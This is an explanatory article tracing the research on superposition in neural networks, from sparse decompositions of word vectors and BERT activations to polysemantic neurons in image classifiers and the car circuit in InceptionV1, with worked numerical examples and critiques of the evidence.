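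They made 100 such words, varying the ratio between the frequencies of the two original words. Each new word's vector lay close to the plane containing the two original vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the plane averaged 0.97, where 1 would mean the vector lies exactly in the plane. For a random vector in 300 dimensions, the cosine would typically be about 0.08.

The weights depended on how common the two words were. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1. If it was r times as frequent as the other, the rarer word had a weight of about

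1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r

so a word ten times rarer than its partner still had half its partner's weight. Arora and colleagues welcomed this, because it would make uncommon senses easier to detect. The formula was only a rough fit, however. The correlation between the rarer word's weight and the logarithm was 0.67, and the formula makes no sense for ratios above 100, where the weight would be negative.

### A model of text with a drifting topic

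To explain why the vectors add, Arora and colleagues used a mathematical model of how text arises. At each point in a text there is a topic, which they call a discourse and represent by a vector c. The probability that the next word is w depends on the dot product between c and the word's vector:

Pr(w | c) ∝ exp(c·v_w)

If two words have dot products of 5 and 0 with the current topic, the first is about 148 (e⁵) times as likely to appear. The topic drifts slowly, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. When the researchers fitted the model to Wikipedia, a typical topic vector assigned most of the probability to about 100 words. People judged two topics similar if their vectors had a dot product of at least 0.85, and quite different if it was 0.5 or less.

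The preprint describes the topic as taking a slow random walk over the surface of a sphere. The 2018 version uses a variant in which the topic vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Its second theorem concerns a word with two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times. As the text grows longer, the word's vector approaches the sum of the two sense vectors with the weights

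α = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂/(f₁ + f₂)

This is because, in this model, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. Suppose *tie* occurs 1,000 times, 600 times as clothing and 400 times as a drawn match. The average vector of the surrounding words is then 0.6 times the average for the clothing uses plus 0.4 times the average for the match uses. A linear transformation preserves these weights, so the vector for *tie* combines the two senses in roughly the same proportions.

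The theorem and the preprint's formula agree when the two senses are equally common, apart from the overall length of the vector. They diverge when one sense is rare:

| Frequency ratio | Weights from the preprint's formula | Weights from the 2018 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 10 to 1 | 1 and 0.50 | 0.91 and 0.09 |
| 50 to 1 | 1 and 0.15 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

So under the theorem, a rare sense loses the advantage it had in the preprint. When Arora and colleagues apply the theorem later in the paper, they treat each weight as proportional to how often the sense occurs, and note that this ignores some smaller logarithmic terms.

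### How well does the sum fit?

The 2018 version repeats the experiment with merged words on a larger scale and compares each learned vector with the one the theorem predicts. With few merged words, the cosine between the two was as high as 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even when the researchers merged 30,000 pairs, or about 90 per cent of the vocabulary. A worse fit was to be expected then, because most of the words surrounding a merged word were themselves merged.

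A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in 300 dimensions, but it leaves about half of the vector's squared length unexplained. Even a high cosine is weak evidence about rare senses. If one word is ten times as common as the other, and their original vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the rarer word contributes only about 1 per cent of the predicted vector's squared length. In a version of the test with word2vec, the average error was between 20 and 32 per cent of the squared length, so a missing rare sense could easily go unnoticed.

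The researchers also tested real ambiguous words. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, gives a definition and example sentences for each sense of a word. They turned this text into a vector for each sense, then measured how close the word's vector came to some weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for a version of word2vec and 0.76 for their own type of word vector. With three senses, a random vector would score about 0.1. The test allowed any weights, so it supports the claim that word vectors are sums of senses but doesn't check the theorem's formula for the weights. The researchers described the test as a substitute for labelling the senses of many words by hand throughout a corpus.

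### Finding the atoms

The parts of the vector for *tie* cannot be identified from their sum alone, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by decomposing all the word vectors at once. If the clothing sense of *tie* belongs to a topic that also produces *shoe* and *jacket*, one vector for that topic should be part of all three words' vectors.

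They found such vectors with sparse coding, or dictionary learning, a method that neuroscientists and image-processing researchers already used. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had proposed it as a strategy that the visual cortex might employ. Arora and colleagues cite their 1997 paper, so the borrowing from neuroscience is documented. Applied to word vectors, sparse coding looks for a set of m vectors of length 1, called atoms, such that

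v_w = α_w,1 A₁ + α_w,2 A₂ + … + α_w,m A_m + noise

for every word w, with at most k of the weights different from zero. It chooses the atoms and the weights together, so as to make the total squared length of the noise terms as small as possible.

The researchers used k-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It holds the atoms fixed while it finds the best few weights for each word, then adjusts the atoms to fit the words better. If k were 1, each word would belong to a single group, and the atoms would be roughly the centres of the groups. With a larger k, a word can belong to several groups.

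The limit on the number of weights is needed because a large set of atoms allows many exact decompositions of the same vector. For example, three unit vectors A, B and C at 120 degrees to each other in a plane add up to zero, so A + B equals −C. Sparse coding selects −C because it uses one atom, even if the vector came from A and B. A method that also rules out negative weights gives A + B. Arora and colleagues allowed negative weights, but nearly all the weights they found were positive. They suggested that the topics in which a word occurs explain its use better than those in which it does not.

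They decomposed the 300-dimensional vectors of about 60,000 words, trained on a three-billion-word copy of Wikipedia. The best results came from about 2,000 atoms, with at most five atoms per word. Each atom therefore helps represent up to 150 words on average. The researchers called them "atoms of discourse" and identified the topic of each by the words closest to it. One atom is near *membrane*, *mitochondria* and *cytosol*, and another is near *orchestra*, *philharmonic* and *conductor*.

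The five atoms for *tie* are as follows. The labels in the last column are interpretations of the nearby words.

| Words nearest to the atom | Likely topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Clothing |
| season, teams, winning | Sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Drawn matches |
| wires, cables, wiring | Electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | Opera |

The clothing and drawn-match atoms correspond to dictionary senses, but sport takes up two atoms, and opera has no obvious connection with *tie*. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that the last one or two atoms for a word are often mistakes. One cause is that every word has the same limit of five atoms, whether it has two senses or ten. They tried varying the limit with word frequency and raising it for all words, but neither helped. When they raised it, the additional weights were so small that they could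 not distinguish real senses from noise.

In sparse coding, the researcher chooses the number of atoms, so the figure of 2,000 needs other support. Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm several times from different random starting points and found that a large fraction of the atoms in one run had a close match in another. When they pooled two runs and removed the duplicates, about 2,000 atoms remained. They discarded around 100 atoms that had no close words or that appeared in very many words, since these did not seem to mean anything.

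In the preprint, they also decomposed the atoms themselves, expressing each as a sum of at most two vectors from a new set of 200, which captured broader topics. The atom for biochemistry was approximately a combination of the vectors for biology and chemistry.

These results involve two of the three meanings of "superposition". The vector for *tie* is a sum of vectors for its senses, which resembles the superposition of patterns. The 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions correspond to the superposition of features, since at most 300 of their directions can be mutually orthogonal. Arora and colleagues used the word only for the sum of senses, writing that the senses lie "in linear superposition" within the word's vector.

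Word vectors also differ from the activations that the superposition hypothesis describes. A feature in a network is active for only some inputs, whereas the vector for *tie* contains all the word's senses, even in a sentence that uses only one. The senses add up because the algorithm averages over every occurrence of the word.

### Can the atoms identify a word's meanings?

To measure how well the atoms capture word senses, Arora and colleagues devised a test they called the police lineup. It uses 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses. College students described each sense with eight related words taken from dictionaries. The description of one sense of *bat*, for instance, includes *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave*, while another includes *ball*, *cricket* and *baseball*. In each trial, a person or a program sees an ambiguous word and 20 descriptions, and must pick out the ones that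 describe the word's true senses. The rest describe randomly chosen senses of other words.

The program works as follows:

1. Find the five atoms for the word, and the five for each of its inflected forms, such as the plural or past tense.
2. For each atom, score every description by its similarity to the atom and to the word's own vector. Subtract the description's average similarity to all atoms and all words, since some descriptions resemble almost everything.
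3. Keep the two best descriptions for each atom.
4. Return the descriptions with the highest scores overall.

When it returned four descriptions per word, 65 per cent of its choices were correct (its precision) and it found 75 per cent of the true senses (its recall). Choosing four at random would give a precision of about 18 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent.

The researchers gave the same test to ten graduate students in science and engineering, half of them native speakers of English. The preprint reports their average scores:

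| Participant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 85% | 79% |
| Non-native speakers | 74% | 54% |
| Program, four choices per word | 65% | 75% |

An earlier version of the program, described in the preprint, returned two senses per word. Its precision was 76 per cent and its recall 50 per cent, close to the average for non-native speakers, so Arora and colleagues likened their method to a non-native speaker. The comparison is based on five people with seven to ten years of English, each of whom saw only 20 words. Their precision ranged from 51 to 94 per cent.

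The program also compares each description with the word's own vector, so the test does not measure the atoms alone. It does this because English has far more than 2,000 word senses, and an atom is often too broad to identify one. The wrong descriptions come from random words, so a program can reject many of them by topic. Distinguishing two closely related senses of the same word would be harder.

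The program's performance depended on the word vectors it used. With GloVe vectors, its precision fell by about 2 percentage points and its recall by about 6. With the vectors that Murphy and colleagues published in 2012, precision fell by 25 points and recall by 28.

The atoms method had mixed results on existing tests. In one, from a 2010 competition, a program must group passages containing an ambiguous word by the word's sense. The method did better than two earlier systems, but its ranking against a third depended on the measure used. In a test of how similar two words are in context, it came a close second to a system that had been retrained on the original text to produce separate vectors for each sense. The atoms method uses only the finished word vectors, so the near tie supports the claim that those vectors already contain information about senses.

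The method could also find senses missing from the WordNet dictionary. When the researchers used the atoms for *ring* to search for example sentences, the top result was about commutative rings, a mathematical structure.

### Goh's faces and captions

Word2vec and GloVe are shallow systems that assign each word a fixed vector. Later in 2016, Gabriel Goh asked in his post *Decoding the Thought Vector* whether the vectors inside deeper networks had the same structure. He credited Arora and colleagues with finding it in word vectors. Goh later took part in the work on vision models that gave the superposition hypothesis its name.

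A "thought vector", a term Goh attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, is the activation vector between the two halves of a network. The first half, the encoder, compresses an input such as a photograph into this vector, which is a short list of numbers. The second half, the decoder, turns the vector into an output, such as a copy of the photograph or a caption for it. Earlier work had found that directions in the space of these vectors could have meanings. For example, averaging the vectors of several smiling faces gives a "smile vector", and adding it to the vector for another face makes the decoder draw that face smiling.

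In a section headed "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", Goh proposed that the entire thought vector might be a sum of such directions, which he also called atoms. The vector for a man with short hair and sunglasses would then be roughly the sum of the atoms for "man", "short hair" and "sunglasses".

Goh relied on sparsity to let the atoms outnumber the entries of the vector, and compared the atoms to tags. The list of available tags can be very long if each item has only a few.

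To find the atoms, he recorded a network's thought vectors for its training data and applied k-SVD, the algorithm Arora and colleagues had used. He started with an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) trained on photographs of celebrities. Adding individual atoms to a face changed its angle, lighting, expression or facial hair. A few atoms were enough to reconstruct a generic face, and more atoms added the details that made it recognisable. He could also use the atoms to search the photographs for features such as sunglasses.

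The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for images. Its atoms corresponded to sentence fragments such as "holding a cat" or "a black and white photo of", and they helped explain some of its mistakes. In one picture, Lego figures stood near a computer keyboard, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. When Goh decomposed the thought vector, he found one atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders. The encoder had detected the figures but misidentified them as skateboarders, and the decoder had left them out of the caption.

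The decoder also limited how an atom could affect the caption. Combining the atom for "statue" with one for snowboarding produced "a statue of a man riding a horse" instead of a statue of a snowboarder. Goh attributed this to the lack of snowboarder statues in the network's training data. The caption was therefore not a simple sum of the atoms' meanings, even if the network's thought vector was a sum of their directions.

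In the face network, both adding and subtracting an atom had a meaning, but in the captioner, negative weights were small and seemed meaningless. Goh suggested that this was because the captioner's activation function prevented negative entries in the thought vector, so atoms could only add to one another.

The evidence in the post is a set of selected examples. Goh labelled the atoms himself, and in one case he left out two with small weights because he considered them misclassifications. He presented the idea as a hypothesis and ended with questions he could not answer, including whether the sparse structure came from the data or from the design of the network. He also asked whether the network really represented its inputs as sums of atoms or whether such sums were only a good approximation.

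### Do the atoms of a sentence make sense?

Trifonov and colleagues applied the method to sentences and added a measure of interpretability. They trained an autoencoder to compress each sentence into a vector of 500 numbers, then used k-SVD to express these vectors in terms of 2,000 atoms. For each atom, they selected the ten sentences in which it had the largest weight and calculated how similar those sentences were in meaning. They did the same for the 500 original units to see whether the atoms were easier to interpret.

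The scores below are averages for 15 atoms per sentence. Scores closer to zero mean that the sentences were more alike.

| Sentences | Random pairs | Original units | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | −3.12 | −3.00 | −2.86 |
| Film dialogue | −2.06 | −1.85 | −1.88 |

For captions, the atoms were more coherent than the units, but for film dialogue they were slightly less coherent. The atom weights also lost information, doing worse than the original sentence vectors on all eleven tests of usefulness for other tasks, such as classifying questions or judging whether a review was positive. Trifonov and colleagues got better results by making the autoencoder produce sparse codes during training. This produces a more interpretable network but does not help interpret an existing one.

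### From word vectors to transformers

Zhang and colleagues returned to word vectors in 2019, using a form of sparse coding that allowed no negative weights and did not fix the number of atoms per word. The team included Olshausen and Brian Cheung, who led the many-models work of the same year. Adding four times their atom for "female" to the vector for *king* gave a vector whose nearest word was *queen*. Adding four times the atom for "vehicle" to the vector for *hospital* gave *ambulance*. The team could not identify the meaning of a little under 10 per cent of the atoms.

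Two years later, Olshausen and others applied the method to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The paper cites Arora and colleagues and the 2019 study as precedents. It illustrates the earlier work with the word *apple*, whose vector was 22 per cent "mobile and IT", 16 per cent "fruit", 11 per cent "organism" and 9 per cent "dessert". The remaining 42 per cent came from other atoms.

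The transformer was BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token in each layer. Unlike word2vec, BERT gives a word a different vector in each context. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information from early layers can persist into later ones. Yun and colleagues therefore looked for a single set of atoms, which they called transformer factors, to represent the vectors in all the layers.

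For each activation vector x, their method chooses the weights α that minimise

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m)

where the columns of Φ are the factors and none of the weights can be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large weights. If the factors were orthogonal and of length 1, the best weight for each would be its dot product with x, minus λ, or zero if that came out negative. This is the same operation as adding a negative bias before a ReLU. With λ at 0.27, the value they used, a dot product of 0.2 gives a weight of 0 and a dot product of 1 gives a weight of 0.73. Because the penalty replaces a fixed limit, the number of active factors can vary from one token to the next.

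In the vectors that enter the first layer, one factor was active for every sense of the word *left*, including the left hand and the left wing of a political party. By layer 2, its strongest examples mostly used *left* to mean "departed", and by layer 4 all of them did. Yun and colleagues checked this on texts in which people had labelled each word's part of speech. Using only this factor's activation at layer 4, they could tell whether *left* was a verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3 per cent, and an older program 94.1 per cent.

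The comparison favours the factor, because the researchers fitted their classifier to the single word *left*, whereas the other two programs label parts of speech in general. It still shows that one direction can carry almost all the information needed for this distinction. By layer 4, BERT has used context to separate the senses, which the word vectors of 2016 did not do, so the factor for "departed" is active when the word has that meaning and mostly inactive otherwise. This is much closer to what the superposition hypothesis calls a feature.

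Factors that were most active in later layers tended to respond to patterns involving several words. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples at layer 6 matched this pattern, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10.

The researchers interpreted another factor as a detector for runs of adjectives, and tested this by altering a review that described an album as "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". The factor's activation was 9.5 for the original and 9.2 with other positive adjectives. It fell to 8.2 with negative adjectives and 6.2 with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic". An unrelated sentence scored 0. The neutral version has just as many adjectives in a row, so the factor probably responds partly to praise or criticism, which the description "runs of adjectives"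 leaves out. Because the test varied only the text, it doesn't show whether BERT's later layers use the factor. Testing that would require changing the factor's strength inside the network and observing the output.

Yun and colleagues found a factor at layer 10 that was active when a text repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were. Its strongest examples included a passage that quoted the same song lyric twice and a list in which a phrase about airline passengers appeared three times.

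## How were neurons with several unrelated meanings discovered?

The individual entries of a word vector rarely mean anything, but some neurons in image classifiers appeared to detect recognisable things. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies that found one neuron for table lamps and another for bicycle wheels. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons were the right parts of a network to study. In the process, they found neurons that responded to several unrelated things.

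Most of these classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same neurons to every patch of an image. Researchers usually treat all copies of a neuron as one unit, also called a filter or channel. Its activations form a map of where in the image it responds.

### Two ways to find out what activates a neuron

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and pick out those that activate it most. These dataset examples can be misleading. If they all show dogs on grass, the neuron might respond to the dogs or to the grass.

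The other method creates an image to activate the neuron. It starts with random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that this technique separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. For a neuron that responds to grass, the optimised image should contain grass but no dogs.

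Without constraints, optimisation tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore blur or shift the image during optimisation, or use a second model to keep it realistic. Strong constraints make it hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which come from the constraints. Optimisation also usually produces one extreme example, so it can miss some of the things that activate a neuron. Dataset examples are more varied and can include images that activate the neuron only moderately.

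### Are single neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used dataset examples to test whether single neurons were special, comparing them with random directions, which combine all the neurons in the layer. To find the top images for a direction, they took its dot product with each image's activation vector.

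For example, suppose two images have the activation vectors (3, 0) and (2, 2). The first image activates the first neuron more, but the second scores higher along the direction (0.71, 0.71), with 2.8 compared to 2.1.

Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated single neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits and in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The top images for a neuron had something in common, such as a round stroke at the bottom of the digit. The top images for random directions also shared features, such as a loop at the lower left of the digit. The researchers concluded that the space of activations carried the meaning, rather than the individual neurons, and compared this with word vectors.

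However, the researchers judged the images by eye, and people can often find something in common among a few similar pictures. The researchers also acknowledged that the top images did not explain how the network behaved on other inputs.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim using labelled images. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. To score a neuron against a concept, they followed these steps:

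1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image locations.
2. Highlight the parts of each image where its activation is above that level.
3. Across the dataset, divide the area that is both highlighted and labelled with the concept by the area that is either highlighted or labelled.

The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04.

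They then took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and randomly rotated the axes of its fifth convolutional layer, which replaced each of the layer's 256 units with a mixture of all of them. The rotated units matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the originals. If random directions were as meaningful as single neurons, the two numbers should have been about the same. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

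The rotation did not destroy any information. If the next layer reverses it before doing its usual calculation, the network produces exactly the same output. The original axes were therefore easier to interpret even though the network could work equally well with others. (An axis can be special because the network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately.)

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Network Dissection* scored units over whole datasets, whereas the 2013 study examined only the top images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the rotation experiment, reports that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated unit looked very consistent, but the unit scored lower than the original neuron over the full dataset. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random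 directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did, which fits both studies.

The rotation experiment does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron could count as a detector for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues labeled it with only its best match. Suppose a neuron highlights 100 pixels, half of them on cats and half on cars, and cats cover 500 pixels in total. Its score for cats is 50/550, or about 0.09. That is high enough to count the neuron as a cat detector, and its label would not mention cars.

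Human judgements partly supported the labels. For 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer, people agreed with descriptions from an earlier study. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human descriptions. The method also worked on other types of network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports neurons for trees in both a scene classifier and an image generator, although nobody had taught either network the concept of a tree.

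### How many neurons does a concept need?

A random direction is unlikely to be the best one for a particular concept, so Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used training examples to find a useful combination of neurons for each concept. They kept AlexNet fixed and learned a weight for every filter in a layer. For each concept, they compared this weighted combination with the best single filter on segmentation (marking where the concept appeared) and classification (deciding whether it appeared at all). The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well.

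| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 88% |
| 2 | 87% | 90% |
| 3 | 84% | 85% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 76% | 88% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a combination can always give all its weight to one filter and so, in principle, should never do worse than a single filter. Fong and Vedaldi attributed the exceptions mainly to concepts with few training examples and to very small objects, which made training unstable.

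Combinations of filters did up to four times better than single filters even for colours. In the fifth layer, classification stopped improving at about 50 filters for most types of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Segmentation needed about 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

The best single filter also missed many examples. For "dog" and "train", it often highlighted nothing in the right place, usually because its activation never passed the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommended showing examples from across the range of scores. In their dog and aeroplane examples, the combinations gave useful results even near the bottom of the range, but the single filters made sense only towards the top.

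This is consistent with the rotation experiment, because a neuron can match a concept better than a random direction does and still carry only part of the information about it. In the later layers, for about 80 per cent of concepts, filters that did well alone also tended to receive larger weights in the combination.

The learned weights behaved a little like word vectors. Adding the weights for "blue" to those for "grass" and subtracting those for "green" gave a vector closest to the weights for "sky", although the cosine similarity was only 0.17. The weights are directions for reading a concept out of the layer, which may differ from the directions the network adds when the concept is present.

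Fong and Vedaldi also argued that a network may need to represent far more concepts than a layer has filters, in which case at least some concepts must use combinations of filters. This supports a distributed code, but not necessarily superposition of features, because some of those concepts might be combinations of a smaller set of features, like O'Reilly and Busby's scenes.

### Neurons that respond to several views of one thing

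A neuron that responds to many concepts can still have a single meaning if those concepts are related. Fong and Vedaldi found a filter that responded to sheep, horses and cows. It seemed to detect the torsos of grazing animals, a concept the dataset had no label for.

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied what they called multifaceted neurons, which respond to very different views of the same thing. In their version of AlexNet, the output neuron for "grocery store" responded to rows of fruit, a cashier and the front of a shop. They noted that researchers had found a similar neuron in the human brain, which responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her printed name.

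Ordinary optimisation tends to mix these views in one image. To separate them, Nguyen and colleagues took about 1,300 training photographs of each class and grouped them into ten clusters according to the network's activations. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, then started the optimisation from each blurred average instead of noise. For the bell pepper class, this produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers.

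For each hidden neuron, the researchers used the 1,000 images from a set of 50,000 that activated it most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but those in higher layers had increasingly varied ones.

Two hidden layers near the output were harder to explain. The optimised image for one neuron looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 images also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might detect "something underwater". But the larger set of images included bells, human faces and trucks.

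They considered whether the neuron responded to a mixture of unrelated things, responded to a round outline resembling goggles, or was one part of a distributed code. They tried two methods of finding which pixels caused the response, but neither settled the question. The neuron may have been polysemantic, but they could not tell whether it had several meanings or one obscure one.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues distinguished polysemantic features, which respond to multiple unrelated properties, from pure features, which respond to a single property. They used "multifaceted" for both polysemantic neurons and neurons that combine related cases, such as dog heads facing left and right. The word is clearer when reserved for related cases, as in the grocery-store example.

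### Cats and cars in one neuron

A clearer example of a polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won an image-classification contest in 2014. Unit 55 in its mixed4e layer (4e:55) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

*Feature Visualization* revealed a neuron's unrelated meanings by optimising several images at once to activate it, while penalising images that resembled one another. The penalty measured resemblance by comparing which filters in the layer tended to respond together in each image. For neuron 4e:55, the resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars. The article called neurons like this "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggested that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

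The same method could also reveal a shared property. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, ordinary optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the more varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur texture. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

No such property emerged for 4e:55. Olah and colleagues made the argument explicit in 2020, pointing out that the optimised images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. If the neuron had detected something that cats and cars share, such as a smooth curve, optimisation could have increased its activation by drawing that alone, without needing to add whiskers to one image and a car to another.

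AISafety.info, an introductory website, illustrates this with "sleekness". A neuron that detected sleek things should also respond to snakes and ferrets. The site reports that experiments on neurons of this kind found responses only to cats and cars, but it does not identify the experiments.

The images are strong evidence against an obvious shared property, but they cannot rule out one that people fail to recognise. The penalty for similar images can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons had seemed mysterious until they found a simple explanation. One group of these neurons responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, which helps locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. They did not think 4e:55 had such an explanation, and attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition.

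### Why polysemantic neurons make networks harder to analyse

If every neuron had one meaning, each weight would describe how one feature affects another. A positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron would mean that wheels count as evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five meanings, the weight governs 25 possible connections between features. Olah and colleagues emphasised that researchers cannot consider these connections individually. A path through three such neurons would cover 125 combinations of meanings.

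Most of those connections may be side effects, because other neurons can cancel them. Suppose neuron A responds to both cats and cars, and neuron B responds only to cats, each with strength 1. A later car detector could give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1:

| Input | Activations of A and B | Input to the car detector |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 1, 1 | 0 |

The car detector works correctly, but a researcher who looks only at the weight from A could think cats are evidence for cars. To understand that weight, the researcher also has to know what B does. In a real layer, hundreds of neurons may affect the result.

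Researchers began looking for combinations of neurons that were easier to interpret. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but still groups them using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations with a few patterns that have no negative values. These patterns summarise how the network responds to one image, so each new image needs its own set.

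*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a method that records one activation vector from each of a million images, places similar vectors near each other on a map, and averages those in each cell of a grid. Optimisation then produces a picture for each average. The article compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, from which a reader learns less about English than from the words they form. An atlas shows which activations occur together but does not separate the features within them. In one layer of InceptionV1, sand and water appear in different places on the map, but in a later layer they appear together.

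Studying directions instead of individual neurons may not always reveal features with a single meaning. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many combinations of neurons are polysemantic too, and argued that directions cannot describe how networks use nonlinear operations to organise their representations.

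## What did the Circuits articles of 2020 and 2021 claim?

The Circuits articles are a series of studies of image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1, that appeared in the online journal Distill from March 2020. They start from the view that Black and colleagues later disputed, that features correspond to directions. In *Zoom In*, the first of them, Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of a neural network.
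2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can work out what a circuit computes.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In" (2020) called its claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Its own third claim had the weakest support. The article reported curve detectors in four well-known networks but described this evidence as anecdotal.

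The essay appeared on 10 March 2020, but its ideas are older. According to a historical note, Olah presented them in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualisation and AI. He began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. The note covers the essay as a whole and does not mention superposition, so 2019 is only a likely date for that idea.

### Reading the weights

To interpret a weight, a researcher first has to know what the neurons at both ends detect. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the optimised image for a neuron to a variable name in a computer program, and the weights to the program's code.

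In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is usually a grid of weights, one for each relative position. In InceptionV1, for example, a 5 × 5 grid connects each neuron that detects small curves to each neuron in a later layer that detects larger ones. If both neurons respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron therefore responds when the earlier one detects a piece of curve at each point along a longer curve. If the two respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

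This reading simplifies the network. InceptionV1 computes many of these connections in two steps, with a ReLU in between. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU.

The researchers checked their account of the curve detectors in several ways, such as drawing artificial curves and rotating photographs. In the most demanding check, they built the circuit by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-made curve neurons responded much like the originals to curves of many sizes and orientations.

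A second circuit, for dog heads, runs through four layers. Separate neurons detect left-facing and right-facing heads and inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both. These later neurons are multifaceted but not polysemantic.

### The car circuit

The third circuit gave superposition its name. It has three stages:

1. Neurons in earlier layers detect parts of cars, including windows and wheels.
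2. A neuron in layer mixed4c combines these parts. It responds when there are windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom, which makes it a car detector.
3. The next layer has no such car detector. Instead, the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs.

Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had a pure car neuron and then mixed the car feature with others. They took this to rule out the possibility that cars and dogs are so entangled in the network's calculations that mixed neurons are hard to avoid. They did not mean that the network has intentions.

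The Circuits articles claimed that mixing features saves neurons for more important tasks. If cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still detect which one is present, so the car feature does not need its own neuron.

For example, suppose four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, and a car activates all four at half strength. A later unit detects the first breed from the first neuron's activation. Another detects cars by adding half of each activation. Both units then subtract 0.5 and apply a ReLU.

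| In the patch | Activations | Output for breed 1 | Output for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Breed 1 and car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Breeds 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Four neurons represent five features here, and the later units give the correct output when only one feature is present. When a dog and a car appear together, both outputs are twice as strong as they should be. Two dogs of different breeds produce the same car output as a car does. The code therefore also depends on different breeds rarely appearing in the same patch, which the essay's explanation leaves out.

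In a footnote, Olah and colleagues attributed the effect to the many nearly orthogonal directions in high-dimensional spaces. In the example, the car direction is far from orthogonal to each dog direction, with a dot product of 0.5. If the car feature were spread evenly over 100 dog neurons instead of four, the dot product would be 0.1.

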